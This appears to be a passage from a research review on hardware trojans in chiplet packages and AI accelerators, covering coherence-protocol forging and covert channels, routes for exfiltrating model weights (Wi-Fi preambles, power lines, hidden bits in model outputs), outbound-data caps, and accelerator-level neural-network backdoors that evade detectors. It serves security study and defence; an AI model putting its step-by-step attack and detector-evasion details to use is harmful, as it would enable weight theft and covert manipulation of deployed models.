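In masquerading, the trojan sends a message under another core's identifier. It hides the discard instruction from B's own cache and returns an acknowledgement that appears to come from a different core. The victim then writes its new value, while B's cache keeps the old one.

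In a modifying attack, the trojan changes a message's type. Suppose the victim asks to read a line that a core on chiplet B holds exclusively, and the directory forwards the request to B. The trojan blocks the forwarded request and replies to the victim with a write request, which makes the victim's cache discard its entry while the core on B keeps control of the line.

In a diverting attack, the trojan sends a message to the wrong place. When the victim requests a write, the directory broadcasts the request. The trojan keeps the request from reaching B's cache and redirects it to a third core, whose reply lets the victim continue. B's cache again holds an outdated copy.

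The last three can leave cores with different values for the same address, or make the system hang while a core waits for a reply that never comes. This sabotage is crude because the attacker can't choose the value the victim reads.

### The forging attack

To choose the value, Chacon and colleagues combined these steps into what they call a forging attack. Suppose a program on chiplet A has stored a 1, and the trojan on chiplet B has to replace it with a 5. In the first phase, the trojan obtains ownership of the line:

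1. The trojan monitors coherence messages until the target address appears.
2. It sends the directory a request for exclusive ownership of the line, as a core does before writing.
3. The directory tells all the cores to discard their copies, and A's caches lose the line.
4. The directory forwards the data and the acknowledgements to B. The trojan hides them from the rest of B's cache controller, which never asked for the line.
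5. When the last acknowledgement has arrived, the directory treats B's core as the line's only owner, and the trojan has a current copy of the victim's data.

In the second phase, the trojan imitates a core that has changed the line and now needs the space in its cache for something else:

6. The trojan notifies the directory that it is evicting modified data.
7. The directory acknowledges the notice.
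8. The trojan sends the line with a 5 in place of the 1, and the new value goes into memory.

The program's next read misses in A's caches, fetches the line from memory and returns 5. An unaltered core could have sent the same messages in the same order, so the directory has no basis for rejecting them. A trojan built for theft could copy the line at step 5 and write it back unchanged, but Chacon and colleagues tested only overwriting.

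The test ran in gem5, a software simulator of computer hardware. The simulated processor had 64 cores on eight chiplets, with private caches for each core and four memory controllers. The victim program filled an array with 0s and 1s, then read it back to add up the values. The trojan, on a different chiplet, changed the first value from 1 to 5. The program received no error and used the false value, which would have made its total 4 too high. The attack used no malicious software, and the trojan's chiplet had no permission to use the victim's memory.

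Chacon and colleagues gave the trojan its target address in advance, so their test left out the hardest part of a real attack, which is finding the target. They suggest that a real trojan could pick a target from the broadcasts, but those contain physical addresses, and an operating system can put the same program at different physical addresses each time it runs. A large array that a program fills from start to finish should be fairly easy to recognise, but one password among gigabytes of other data would not be. The paper reports a single successful change, with no success rate over repeated runs, and its only indication of the trojan's size is that it needs a few registers.

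### GETXspy

Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, had already simulated a different attack, GETXspy, on a similar 64-core system. GETXspy is a covert channel that uses GETX requests (the protocol's name for the request in step 2) as a code. The sender, called the spy, is an ordinary program that can read something secret but has no permitted way to pass it on. The chiplet it runs on may be unaltered. The receiver, a trojan on another chiplet, only listens.

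The spy writes to one group of addresses to send a 1 and to another group to send a 0. Each write has to cause a broadcast, but a core that already owns a line can normally write to it again without sending a request. The spy therefore overfills part of the cache. Each address can go into only one of the cache's sets, and in the simulated system a set in the second-level cache held eight lines. The spy cycled through 16 addresses that all belonged to the same set. By the time it came back to the first address, the other lines had pushed that one out, so the write produced a new request. The cycling also pushed the lines out of the directory, whose sets had only four places, so the directory had to broadcast.

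The trojan works out the set from each address it receives. It ignores other traffic until a synchronisation pattern arrives, then reads the bits. The spy and the trojan do not need to share memory. They also do not need to measure access times, which many cache attacks rely on.

Sending 128 bits took 28,924 clock cycles, or about 226 cycles per bit. The simulated cores ran at 1 gigahertz, so this works out to 4.43 million bits per second. Chacon and colleagues give the speed as 4.22 megabits per second, which is right if a megabit means 2²⁰ bits. The transmission used 0.013 percent of the network's bandwidth, so traffic volume alone would be unlikely to reveal the spy.

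At that speed, a prompt of 1,000 one-byte characters would take about two milliseconds to send. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take 35 hours, and the weights would still only have reached another chiplet in the same package. GETXspy is therefore a much greater threat to conversations and encryption keys than to the weights of large models.

A permission check on each request would not catch GETXspy, because the spy writes only to its own memory. Chacon and colleagues point out that an earlier interposer design, which blocks requests that violate memory permissions, would let the attack through.

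The same mechanism could work as a side channel without a spy. The trojan would monitor the broadcasts that ordinary programs cause to detect which addresses they write to. Chacon and colleagues call this a trivial change, though they did not test it. Against a language model, it would reveal less than the attacks on table lookups and expert selections, because those depend on observing what the model reads. The writes might reveal the sizes of some layers and the length of a conversation, but the trojan would miss every write to a cache line that the writing core already owned. A protocol that also broadcast read requests would expose more.

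### Watching for delays

A chiplet might learn something about its neighbours by timing its own memory requests, even if it receives no messages about their data. Suppose a trojan requests a line of its own from memory every microsecond, and the reply usually takes 100 nanoseconds. If replies take 130 nanoseconds for a while and then return to 100, another chiplet was probably using the same links or memory controller.

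The survey *Security of Electrical, Optical and Wireless On-Chip Interconnects* (2023) describes this kind of leak in networks within a single chip. In an attack by Wang and Suh, the attacker monitors the throughput and timing of its own packets to learn about high-security traffic on the same network. In a later version, several malicious blocks take measurements in different places.

The evidence for the same leak between chiplets is weak. Williams et al. and Knechtel et al. both state that a malicious chiplet can infer its neighbours' memory access patterns from contention and delays, but both cite the 2022 paper by Chacon et al., which contains no experiment on contention. The idea is plausible because chiplets share links and memory controllers, but a delay shows only that something else was busy, not which address it accessed. With a language model, an attacker could probably learn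 at most the timing of events, such as the interval between tokens or the boundaries between large layers.

Williams and colleagues also describe a more active method, which the paper does not test. Processors often fetch data before a program needs it. A trojan could issue such early requests for addresses outside its permitted region and observe how the coherence protocol responds. For example, a reply from another core's cache would suggest that that core had used the data recently.

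### From processor cores to AI packages

None of the simulated systems contained an AI accelerator. All 64 cores were general-purpose processor cores, and the attacks involved a program adding up an array and a spy sending bits. For MOESI Hammer, Chacon and colleagues cite a 2010 description of AMD's Opteron processors. They chose identical processor chiplets partly because these were the state of the art and partly because they were more practical to simulate. According to a footnote in the 2021 paper, the chiplets could equally be accelerators or GPUs, provided that they are cache-coherent and share memory. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-based Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed successor to that work, is also about multi-core chiplets. Much the same group, based at Texas A&M and New York University, wrote the attack papers and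 both 2026 reviews.

The trojan's attack is much easier when the protocol broadcasts its messages. Many systems keep a fuller directory and send messages only to the cores that hold a line. Chacon and colleagues argue that the trojan would then only need to request a copy of each line it monitors, and the directory would add it to the list of recipients. That should work for a few known addresses. But a gigabyte contains about 16 million lines, and the trojan would have to request a line again every time the victim wrote to it. It could hardly monitor a whole model this way, and trying would produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

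The CPU is the part of an AI server most like the simulated system. Chacon and colleagues describe the leading chiplet systems of 2021 as mostly identical, cache-coherent, multi-core chiplets, and give AMD's Epyc server processors as an industry example of chiplet integration. A trojan in one CPU chiplet could in principle request a cache line containing part of an unencrypted conversation that another chiplet was handling, but the model weights would rarely be there unless the operator ran the model on the CPU.

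To reach the weights while they are in use, the trojan needs access to the accelerator's own memory. It could use a coherence attack if its chiplet took part in the protocol that covers that memory, could address the lines containing the weights, and nothing checked its requests. The obvious candidates are the two GPU dies in a package like Rubin, or a GPU and the CPU beside it. But neither the attack papers nor the two reviews examine the coherence protocol of a commercial AI accelerator, so they don't show which packages meet these conditions.

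A trojan in the base die of an HBM stack could alter the stored data directly, so an attacker would not need it to mount a forging attack. It also could not mount one, because the stack carries out the memory controller's commands and takes no part in coherence between caches. Coherence attacks are most useful to someone who controls an unimportant compute chiplet and wants to reach the data on an important one.

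If one foundry makes both GPU dies, an attacker there can put a trojan in either. He could read that die's share of the weights without abusing coherence, though a coherent link might give him the other die's share as well.

Compute chiplets from outside vendors are still rare in AI packages but may become more common as the links between chiplets become standard. In *A First Exploration of Fine-Grain Coherence for Integrity Metadata*, Ekemark, Ros and colleagues see strong potential for chiplets from different suppliers to share memory through standard coherence schemes such as Arm's AXI Coherency Extensions or Compute Express Link. Their design detects data tampering in such a system, but they assume that nobody can tamper with the coherence messages, and a forging attack would break that assumption. They consider the assumption reasonable because other researchers have shown how to secure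 coherence transactions. The safety of their design therefore depends on vendors adopting such protection.

Knechtel and colleagues, writing in August 2026, go furthest in applying this work to AI. They argue that a malicious chiplet could exploit predictable language-model traffic to reconstruct a model's architecture or steal its weights. A trojan that only observes traffic might learn the architecture, but to steal the weights it has to request them, and predictable traffic helps only by showing where in memory to find them.

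If nothing blocked those requests, a trojan reading one 64-byte line every 100 nanoseconds could read 70 gigabytes of weights in under two minutes, so speed would not be the main obstacle. A chiplet is unlikely to have room to store that much, so the trojan would have to send the weights on almost as fast as it read them. Overwriting weights would take far less capacity, since one forged line could replace 32 two-byte weights. The false values would stay in memory until someone reloaded the model, because inference never writes over them.

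Nobody in this line of research has reported trying either attack on an AI model. Knechtel and colleagues call multi-vendor chiplet systems for AI "a critical and unaddressed security gap".

### What a chiplet can do without coherence

*An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) examines untrusted chiplets in a simpler system, built from Arm components, where chiplets share memory through read and write requests but have no coherence protocol. A malicious chiplet in this system can send an ordinary read request for an address that belongs to another chiplet, or put a false sender on the request. Chacon and colleagues note that systems without full coherence still use memory messages to communicate, as do common links such as PCIe, which connects CPUs to many accelerators.

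Without coherence, the trojan reads whatever is in shared memory, which may be older than the copy in the victim's cache. Stale data would spoil an attack on fast-changing values, but weights do not change during inference, so a plain read would return the right ones. Stealing weights therefore depends less on coherence than on whether anything checks which addresses a chiplet may request. Tampering is less reliable than reading, because a victim that already has the line in its cache will keep using the correct value until it next fetches the line from memory. If the victim has changed its cached copy, it may also later write that copy over the trojan's false value.

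A chiplet could also spy on a neighbour without using shared memory. *Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) considers a chiplet that contains an antenna or another wireless interface for legitimate communication. An attacker who controls it uses the antenna to pick up electromagnetic signals from the chiplet next to it. No check on network messages could stop this, because the attacker doesn't send any.

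The researchers tested the idea on a simulated circuit that performs one small step of AES encryption, combining an 8-bit input with an 8-bit key and passing the result through a fixed table. They simulated the circuit's supply current for all 256 inputs, then modelled how much of that signal would reach a second chiplet 20 micrometres away. To find the key, they predicted how many output bits would be 1 for each of the 256 possible keys, and chose the one whose predictions best matched the signal.

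A small metal plate on the second chiplet picked up roughly the rate of change of the current. Adding up the samples approximately recovered the shape of the current, and the correct key then stood out. When a millimetre-long wire was used instead, the key was visible only at the very end of the signal, when the circuit's output changed.

The simulated circuit was a 130-nanometre design working alone, with simplified wiring and none of the capacitors that real chips use to steady their power supply. Di Natale and colleagues say their electromagnetic results prove only that some signal leaks across, and urge caution about its strength and quality. A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, and the signals from these would overlap at the antenna. Even on the small embedded computer that BarraCUDA targeted, recovering weights from emissions took millions of measurements.

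## How a trojan gets weights or user data out of the machine

After a trojan copies a secret, the attacker still has to get the copy out of the machine. A trojan in an HBM base die can read weights but has no connection outside the machine. A trojan in a network card could send data out, but the weights of a model in service don't normally pass through the card. The attacker needs a path from the secret to something that can transmit it, and someone in a position to receive the transmission.

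A trojan could leak weights or user data by radio, in ordinary network traffic, to a program that the attacker runs on the same machine, through the chip's power consumption, or in the model's own answers. For AI weights, the most direct evidence is for radio.

### Weights hidden in Wi-Fi frames

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on edge devices, which run a model locally rather than in a data centre. The device has an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. The attacker is the device's designer or foundry, or someone who pays one of them. They know the model's architecture but not its weights.

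One part of the trojan connects the on-chip memory that holds the weights to the radio. The other part sits in the digital section of the radio, in the block that generates the preamble, a fixed pattern at the start of every Wi-Fi frame. The trojan has no trigger. It sends one byte of the weights with each frame and starts over after the last byte.

An ordinary receiver uses the first part of the preamble to detect the frame and synchronise with it, then discards that part. It consists of 12 tones at different frequencies, and the trojan uses eight of them to carry one bit each. The trojan weakens a tone by 15 percent to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. It stores all 256 possible waveforms in a table so that it doesn't have to compute a new one for every frame.

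The attacker's receiver must be within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors. It saves the preamble, corrects it for frequency and phase errors, and separates the tones. It then averages the strength of the four tones that the trojan never changes. A tone below 92.5 percent of that average counts as a 1, and a stronger tone counts as a 0. (The paper's description of the receiver swaps the 1 and the 0.) The bytes arrive in order, so the attacker can fill in the known architecture weight by weight.

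At one byte per frame, the number of frames needed is:

frames = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

A full-length frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds at a Wi-Fi speed of 54 megabits per second, so the trojan leaks 3,105 bytes per second. Barbaza and colleagues tested four models, one of them in two versions:

| Model | Task | Size | Time to leak one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
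| LeNet-5, 8-bit weights | Handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit weights | Handwritten digits | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finding objects in images | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes |
| Spiking network | Hand and arm gestures | 17 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifying images | 22 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

These times assume that the device transmits constantly. If it sent ten frames a second, MobileNet would take 25 days.

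With a strong signal (30 decibels above the noise), the receiver got fewer than one bit in 100 million wrong, and every stolen model matched the original's accuracy after a single copy. At 20 decibels, about the minimum for fast, reliable Wi-Fi, seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, and only the 8-bit LeNet-5 still worked at that error rate. MobileNet began to lose accuracy at error rates below one in ten million, or fewer than 18 wrong bits in the whole model. One flipped bit can turn a 32-bit weight of 0.05 into a number with 38 digits, whereas an 8-bit weight stays within a small range whichever bits flip.

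The attacker can correct the errors by collecting several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. If a byte arrives as 160, 163 and 160, the vote gives 160. Three copies were enough for the 32-bit LeNet-5, and nine were enough for all the models. Sending nine copies of MobileNet takes almost 18 hours. The accuracy results for YOLO11n are weak evidence because they come from only eight images.

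The prototype used two programmable radio boards. The transmitting board had no room for an AI accelerator, so Barbaza and colleagues supplied the weights from outside. Their chip did not run a model, although they call the work the first hardware demonstration of a leak from a chip running one. They demonstrated sending weights out by radio but did not test the connection to the accelerator's memory.

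The trojan was hard to notice in their tests. Weakening the tones by up to 15 percent caused no extra errors at the legitimate receiver, though weakening them by 20 percent did. The trojan added 1 percent to the radio's logic and did not appreciably change its power use. An earlier study had found that this kind of channel evaded the known tests, but a neural network trained on examples of it can now detect it. Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures*, shrank such a network by about 80 percent so that it could run inside a receiver. It was over 97 percent accurate with signals above 20 decibels. At thousands of frames per second, it would still misclassify many frames, so a practical monitor would have to combine results from many of them. The training data cover four known hiding methods, and Barbaza and colleagues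 warn that a new one could escape detection.

### Why a data centre is different

An edge device suits this attack because its radio already transmits, its model may be only a few megabytes, and an attacker can get close to it. A data-centre GPU normally has no Wi-Fi transmitter, so the trojan would need its own or would have to pass the weights to a component that has one. The signal would then have to get out of a guarded building full of metal racks. The model is also far larger. Seven billion 4-bit weights take up 3.5 gigabytes, 160 times as much as MobileNet.

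*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard meant to protect AI labs from the most capable states, would make it even harder to get data out by radio. It bans wireless devices wherever protected models are stored or processed and calls for radio shielding and power conditioning. It is a proposal, so it doesn't describe how existing data centres are built.

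Wired machines can leak by radio too. In *Reflecthernet*, Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026) put two diodes and two resistors into an Ethernet cable. The attacker beams a radio signal at the cable, and the implant changes how the cable reflects it in step with the data. The attacker then decodes the reflection, so the implant doesn't have to transmit anything itself. In an office, they recovered nearly all the traffic from 3 metres away. The target was a 100-megabit link, much slower than the links between AI servers. The attacker would get only what crossed that cable in one direction, and any encrypted traffic would stay encrypted.

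### Exits without a radio

A trojan can hide data in network traffic without adding any packets. Abdelazim and colleagues list a design that encodes the secret in the timing of a wireless device's packets and evades statistical tests for such channels. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (2018) discusses another design, for an encryption block that sends random filler when idle so that observers can't tell when real messages pass. The trojan encodes the key in the filler. An eavesdropper who knows the code can extract the key, and the trojan's designers say the filler looks random to anyone else. Both designs work only if someone can observe the traffic.

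A malicious program can send the stolen data out of the machine for the trojan. *Security of Electrical, Optical and Wireless On-Chip Interconnects* describes an attack in which such a program makes a trojan in the on-chip network copy the packets passing between two other components and deliver the copies to the program. If the program has normal internet access, the trojan doesn't need its own connection to the outside. The attacker must get the program onto the machine, though, perhaps by renting part of it.

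A trojan can leak data through a chip's power consumption, but someone has to measure it. Perez and Pagliarini's trojan leaks data this way. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019) describes another, which generally neither adds nor removes logic. At a particular clock frequency, the cipher's built-in protection against power measurements fails and an attacker can recover the key. Tests on chips made in two different technologies confirmed this.

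Power signals can also travel further along the wiring. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used malware to vary a computer's workload and read the resulting changes in current. They received 1,000 bits per second from a tap on the cable feeding the computer and 10 bits per second from the building's service panel. A trojan could in principle vary the load in the same way, but in a data centre the attacker would have to pick out one machine among thousands.

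The model's answers are the hardest channel to block, because the service exists to send them to strangers. Where two next tokens are equally likely, the choice between them can carry one hidden bit. The attacker poses as a customer and decodes the replies. At one bit per token, a 500-token reply can carry a 256-bit key, but seven billion 4-bit weights would take 56 million such replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this threat for an attacker who controls the whole server. A hardware trojan would need some way to steer the choice of tokens, and none of these studies built a trojan that did so.

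### How long the transfer takes

The time needed to leak a secret is its size divided by the channel's speed. Chacon and colleagues report 4.22 megabits per second for GETXspy, the covert channel that encodes data in coherence requests. They simulated it between two chiplets in one package, so the first row of this table does not describe data leaving a building. The last two rows use the speeds that Guri and colleagues measured.

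| Exit | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 1,000-byte prompt | 7 billion 4-bit weights | 1 trillion 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETXspy, chiplet to chiplet (simulated) | 4.22 million | 61 microseconds | 2 milliseconds | 1.8 hours | 22 days |
| Wi-Fi preamble, one copy | 24,840 | 10 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 13 days | 10 years |
| Tapped power cable | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 8 seconds | 324 days | 254 years |
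| Tapped service panel | 10 | 26 seconds | 13 minutes | 89 years | 25,000 years |

A key or a short prompt can leave through any of these exits before anyone is likely to react, while a large model needs a fast exit that stays open for days or weeks. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 percent, a 22-day transfer has an 80 percent chance of success and a 324-day transfer has about a 4 percent chance.

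Compression shortens the transfer. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it with further training. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6 percent. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. If a trillion-weight model compressed as well, the 22 days in the table would become about three. But their attacker has already taken over the server and can run the compression there. A trojan of a few hundred gates could not compress the weights itself, so it would need help from a program or have to send them uncompressed.

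### Stealing a key from an encryption block

In 2025 Das, Hasler and colleagues at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden built a trojan to steal a key (*Attack on Memory Encryption in MPSoCs using HT-infected AES core*). They placed it in a block that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher, before the data go to memory. The chip consists of separate tiles, and a hardware gatekeeper on each tile blocks any communication that the operating system's kernel has not authorised.

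A malicious program first submits chosen text to the AES block. When certain bits of the text match the values of small counters in the trojan, the block outputs the last of the ten round keys that AES derives from its main key. The derivation is reversible, so the program can calculate the main key. It then reads another program's encrypted data from memory and decrypts it. The gatekeeper doesn't intervene because every request is allowed.

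Das and colleagues had the chip made in a 22-nanometre process. The trojan added 0.11 percent to the area of the AES block and 0.07 percent to its power use. They report no other results for the trojan, and describe the theft of the key and the data without giving measurements of either.

An attacker would also need to change the trigger for an AI accelerator. With the paper's example settings, random data would produce the rarest of the three trigger signals about once in 43 million encryptions. Each encryption covers 16 bytes, so at a terabyte of encrypted data per second, the signal would appear more than a thousand times a second, and the corrupted data would probably reveal the trojan.

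The malicious program can use the key because it can also read the encrypted memory. An attacker who received the same key by radio outside the building would also need a copy of the memory taken while that key was in use, just as a disk key requires the disk and a network key requires a recording of the traffic. A key that authorises actions is useful without any captured data. According to *BeatCoin* (2018), the power-line attack could leak the private key of an offline cryptocurrency wallet in seconds or minutes, and whoever holds that key can spend the money.

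### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, which gives defenders an advantage. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on the rate of outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the weights. Unusual bandwidth use can lead to a block. Anthropic had not yet made the limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult even if an attacker had otherwise taken over much of its systems, but it expected to do so.

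Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so it holds even when monitoring fails. Machines with access to the weights would sit in an isolated enclave, and any larger transfer would travel on encrypted physical media. To stay under the cap, operators could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. The scheme assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave.

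That assumption is weaker for a public service, which may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers, since text generally compresses better than weights, and then lowering the cap. Rinberg and colleagues propose having a separate, trusted server rerun a response with the same random seed and look for words that the model was unlikely to have chosen. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 percent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

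A cap on outbound data has to cover every route out of the machine. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes this point about network connections, which must all be limited wherever the weights are stored. Data can still leave by radio or through a tapped power cable when the network is capped, so the draft standard's shielding and power conditioning have to block those routes.

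Capping how much data can leave the machine does little to protect keys and prompts. If an operator allows 10 gigabytes out per day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, which leaves time to notice the theft. But 312 million 256-bit keys or ten million 1,000-byte prompts could leave in a single day under the same cap. A cap low enough to stop a single key would also stop the service from answering anyone.

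## How a trojan changes what a model outputs

A trojan that changes a model's answers does not have to send anything out of the machine, because the normal service delivers the false answers to the victim. The hard part is changing only the intended answers. The owner would soon notice a chip that got everything wrong, so an attacker usually wants the model to work normally except on inputs they choose.

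A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Suppose a neuron, which computes one such sum, has weights of 0.5 and −1 and receives the inputs 4 and 3. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. To make the output positive, an attacker could change the stored weight from −1 to −0.5, which makes the sum 0.5. They could also change the 3, an intermediate value from the previous layer, to 1, which makes the sum 1. Or they could make the arithmetic unit return 4 for 0.5 × 4, which also makes the sum 1.

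A changed weight affects every user until the software reloads the model, while a changed intermediate value affects only the input that the chip is processing. A faulty multiplier affects whatever the chip calculates on it.

### Swapping weights on their way into the chip

The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of Nvidia's RTX A6000. The researchers found that flipping a single bit in a weight's exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, could cause a massive loss of accuracy in a neural network. The attack comes from another customer sharing the GPU in a cloud, not from a trojan.

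A backdoor does less visible damage, because the model answers normally unless its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. When the pattern is present, the model gives the attacker's answer. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or editing the weights, so defenders scan the model for one or check that its file matches a trusted copy. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put the backdoor in the accelerator, where neither check would find it.

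They first had to deal with the fact that chip designers rarely know which model their accelerator will run. Often nobody has trained it yet. Their trojan therefore does nothing until someone programs it. With a car that recognises traffic signs as the example, the attack goes as follows:

1. A designer, a supplier of licensed blocks or a foundry adds the trojan to the accelerator.
2. Once the car is on the road, the attacker extracts its model and works out which weights to change.
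3. The attacker loads the changes into the trojan, perhaps during a visit to a workshop or through a remote update.
4. As the accelerator fetches weights from memory, the trojan compares their addresses with its list and substitutes the attacker's values.

The accelerator then runs a backdoored network, while the copy in the car's memory stays intact. A cryptographic fingerprint of that copy still matches.

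The trojan has little room for replacement weights, so the attacker wants to change as few as possible. If θ stands for the original weights, δ for the changes, x for a photograph of a stop sign and T for the pattern, the attacker looks for the δ with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies

f(x; θ + δ) = stop

f(x + T; θ + δ) = right of way

Warnecke and colleagues changed only the network's final layer and added a penalty for departing from the original weights. A penalty on the number of changes produced the fewest, in one case only two weights, but the changes were large. This caused a problem during quantization, the conversion of weights to small integers that the accelerator can process quickly. An 8-bit scheme divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into 255 equal steps. If the weights run from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008. If the attacker raises one weight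 to 4, each step becomes about 0.02, and nearly every weight gets a new integer. As a result, the two changes grew to 43,739 after quantization. A penalty on the total size of the changes worked better, changing seven weights both before and after quantization.

The researchers tested the trojan in a commercial Xilinx accelerator design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The network was VGG-16, trained on German traffic signs. The pattern covered 6.25 percent of the image. Without access to the training data, the researchers computed the changes from 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken themselves.

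With 30 changed weights, the accelerator misclassified 78.15 percent of the stop signs that carried the pattern as right-of-way signs. Changing more weights raised the success rate to at most about 83 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 94 percent, the same as for the untampered 8-bit network. The full-precision network scored 97.43 percent, so quantization reduced accuracy more than the backdoor did. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24 percent larger and did not slow it down. The 30 weights appear to be 0.069 percent of the final layer's roughly 44,000 parameters. Warnecke and colleagues describe that figure as a share of the whole model, but VGG-16 has tens of millions of parameters.

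Warnecke and colleagues ran the attack on real hardware, an FPGA, which made the replacement weights easier to load because they could reconfigure the chip. A custom chip would need a built-in way to receive the weights, which they call strictly necessary but did not build. They argue that the attack would also work on chips such as Google's TPU, whose architecture is similar, but they did not test this.

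Small updates to the model might not stop the attack. After the researchers trained three networks for 20 more rounds, the backdoors still had a high success rate. But the trojan finds its targets by their addresses, so an attacker would have to reprogram it after any update that moved the weights in memory. An owner could stop the attack by shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator.

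### Splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip

In *Evil from Within*, the altered network both recognises the pattern and produces the wrong answer. Other designs gave both jobs to the trojan, which had to compare parts of the image with a stored pattern, so a larger pattern needed a larger trojan. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the jobs between the model, which recognises the pattern, and the chip, which produces the wrong answer.

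In the simplest version, the attacker alters one neuron in the network's first layer. They set its weights to zero except where the pattern will appear, and match the remaining weights to the pattern. Suppose the pattern is a square of nine pixels, five white (1) and four black (0). The neuron gets a weight of 1 for each white pixel, −1 for each black pixel and a constant of −4.5. The pattern produces 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Any other arrangement of black and white pixels produces at most 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the result is positive only if the pattern is present.

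One circuit in the chip checks the sign of that result. If it is positive, another circuit changes the network's final scores. An image classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest score. The scores here are 32-bit numbers with an 8-bit exponent, and the trojan adds a constant to the exponent of the score for the attacker's label. Adding 3 multiplies the score by eight, so a score of 2.5 for "cat" would become 20 and probably beat all the others.

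A defender who examined the first layer neuron by neuron might notice the altered one, so Amgain and colleagues designed another version that uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. Deeper neurons don't receive the image directly, so the attacker runs 100 sample images through the network with and without the pattern and looks for neurons that respond differently. The attacker chooses ones that the network can do without, then adjusts their weights to widen the difference. The trojan acts only if all three neurons exceed their thresholds. If an ordinary image had an independent 2 percent chance of exceeding each threshold, about eight in a million such images would exceed all three.

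Amgain and colleagues tested both versions on four standard sets of images, with a 3 × 3 square as the pattern. With one neuron, the attack succeeded every time on every network. This table gives the accuracy lost on ordinary images, in percentage points, and the success rate of the three-neuron version:

| Images | Network | Accuracy lost, one neuron | Accuracy lost, three neurons | Success, three neurons |
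|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | VGG-16 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 96.8% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 97.0% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR10) | VGG-16 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 93.6% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR10) | ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | VGG-16 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 93.0% |
| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 97.0% |

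Without the trojan, the altered models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6 percent of the images that contained the pattern.

The trojan circuits for three neurons would occupy about 100 square micrometres on a 45-nanometre process and use 24 microwatts. That is 0.10 percent of the area and 3.39 percent of the power of a very compact accelerator for VGG-16. In a much larger accelerator for ResNet-18, both figures are about 0.01 percent or less. These are estimates from design software, and Amgain and colleagues report no manufactured chip. They call the trojan practically impossible to detect, but they did not try any hardware detection method on it.

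### Why testing one half finds little

In tests, two software defences failed to flag any of the altered models: Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model change its answer, and MNTD, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. This is little evidence that splitting the backdoor helps it avoid detection, because both tools also missed every model with DFBA, a recent backdoor that sits entirely in the weights.

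Tests of IBD-PSC and TED, two detectors of suspicious inputs, provide better evidence. The detectors caught between 81 and 100 percent of the images that triggered DFBA. With HAMLOCK, they flagged at most 27 percent of the images containing the pattern and a similar share of ordinary images, so they did no better than chance. Both detectors look for signs of a backdoor in how the network processes an image or how its answers change. Without the trojan, the model classifies the images correctly and shows no such signs.

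A customer could also test the finished device while the trojan is active. Amgain and colleagues tried this with STRIP and BBCaL, two detectors that need only the model's inputs and outputs. Both performed at or near chance in most tests. They did no better against another attack, DFBA, so the poor results may be due more to weak detectors than to a strong attack.

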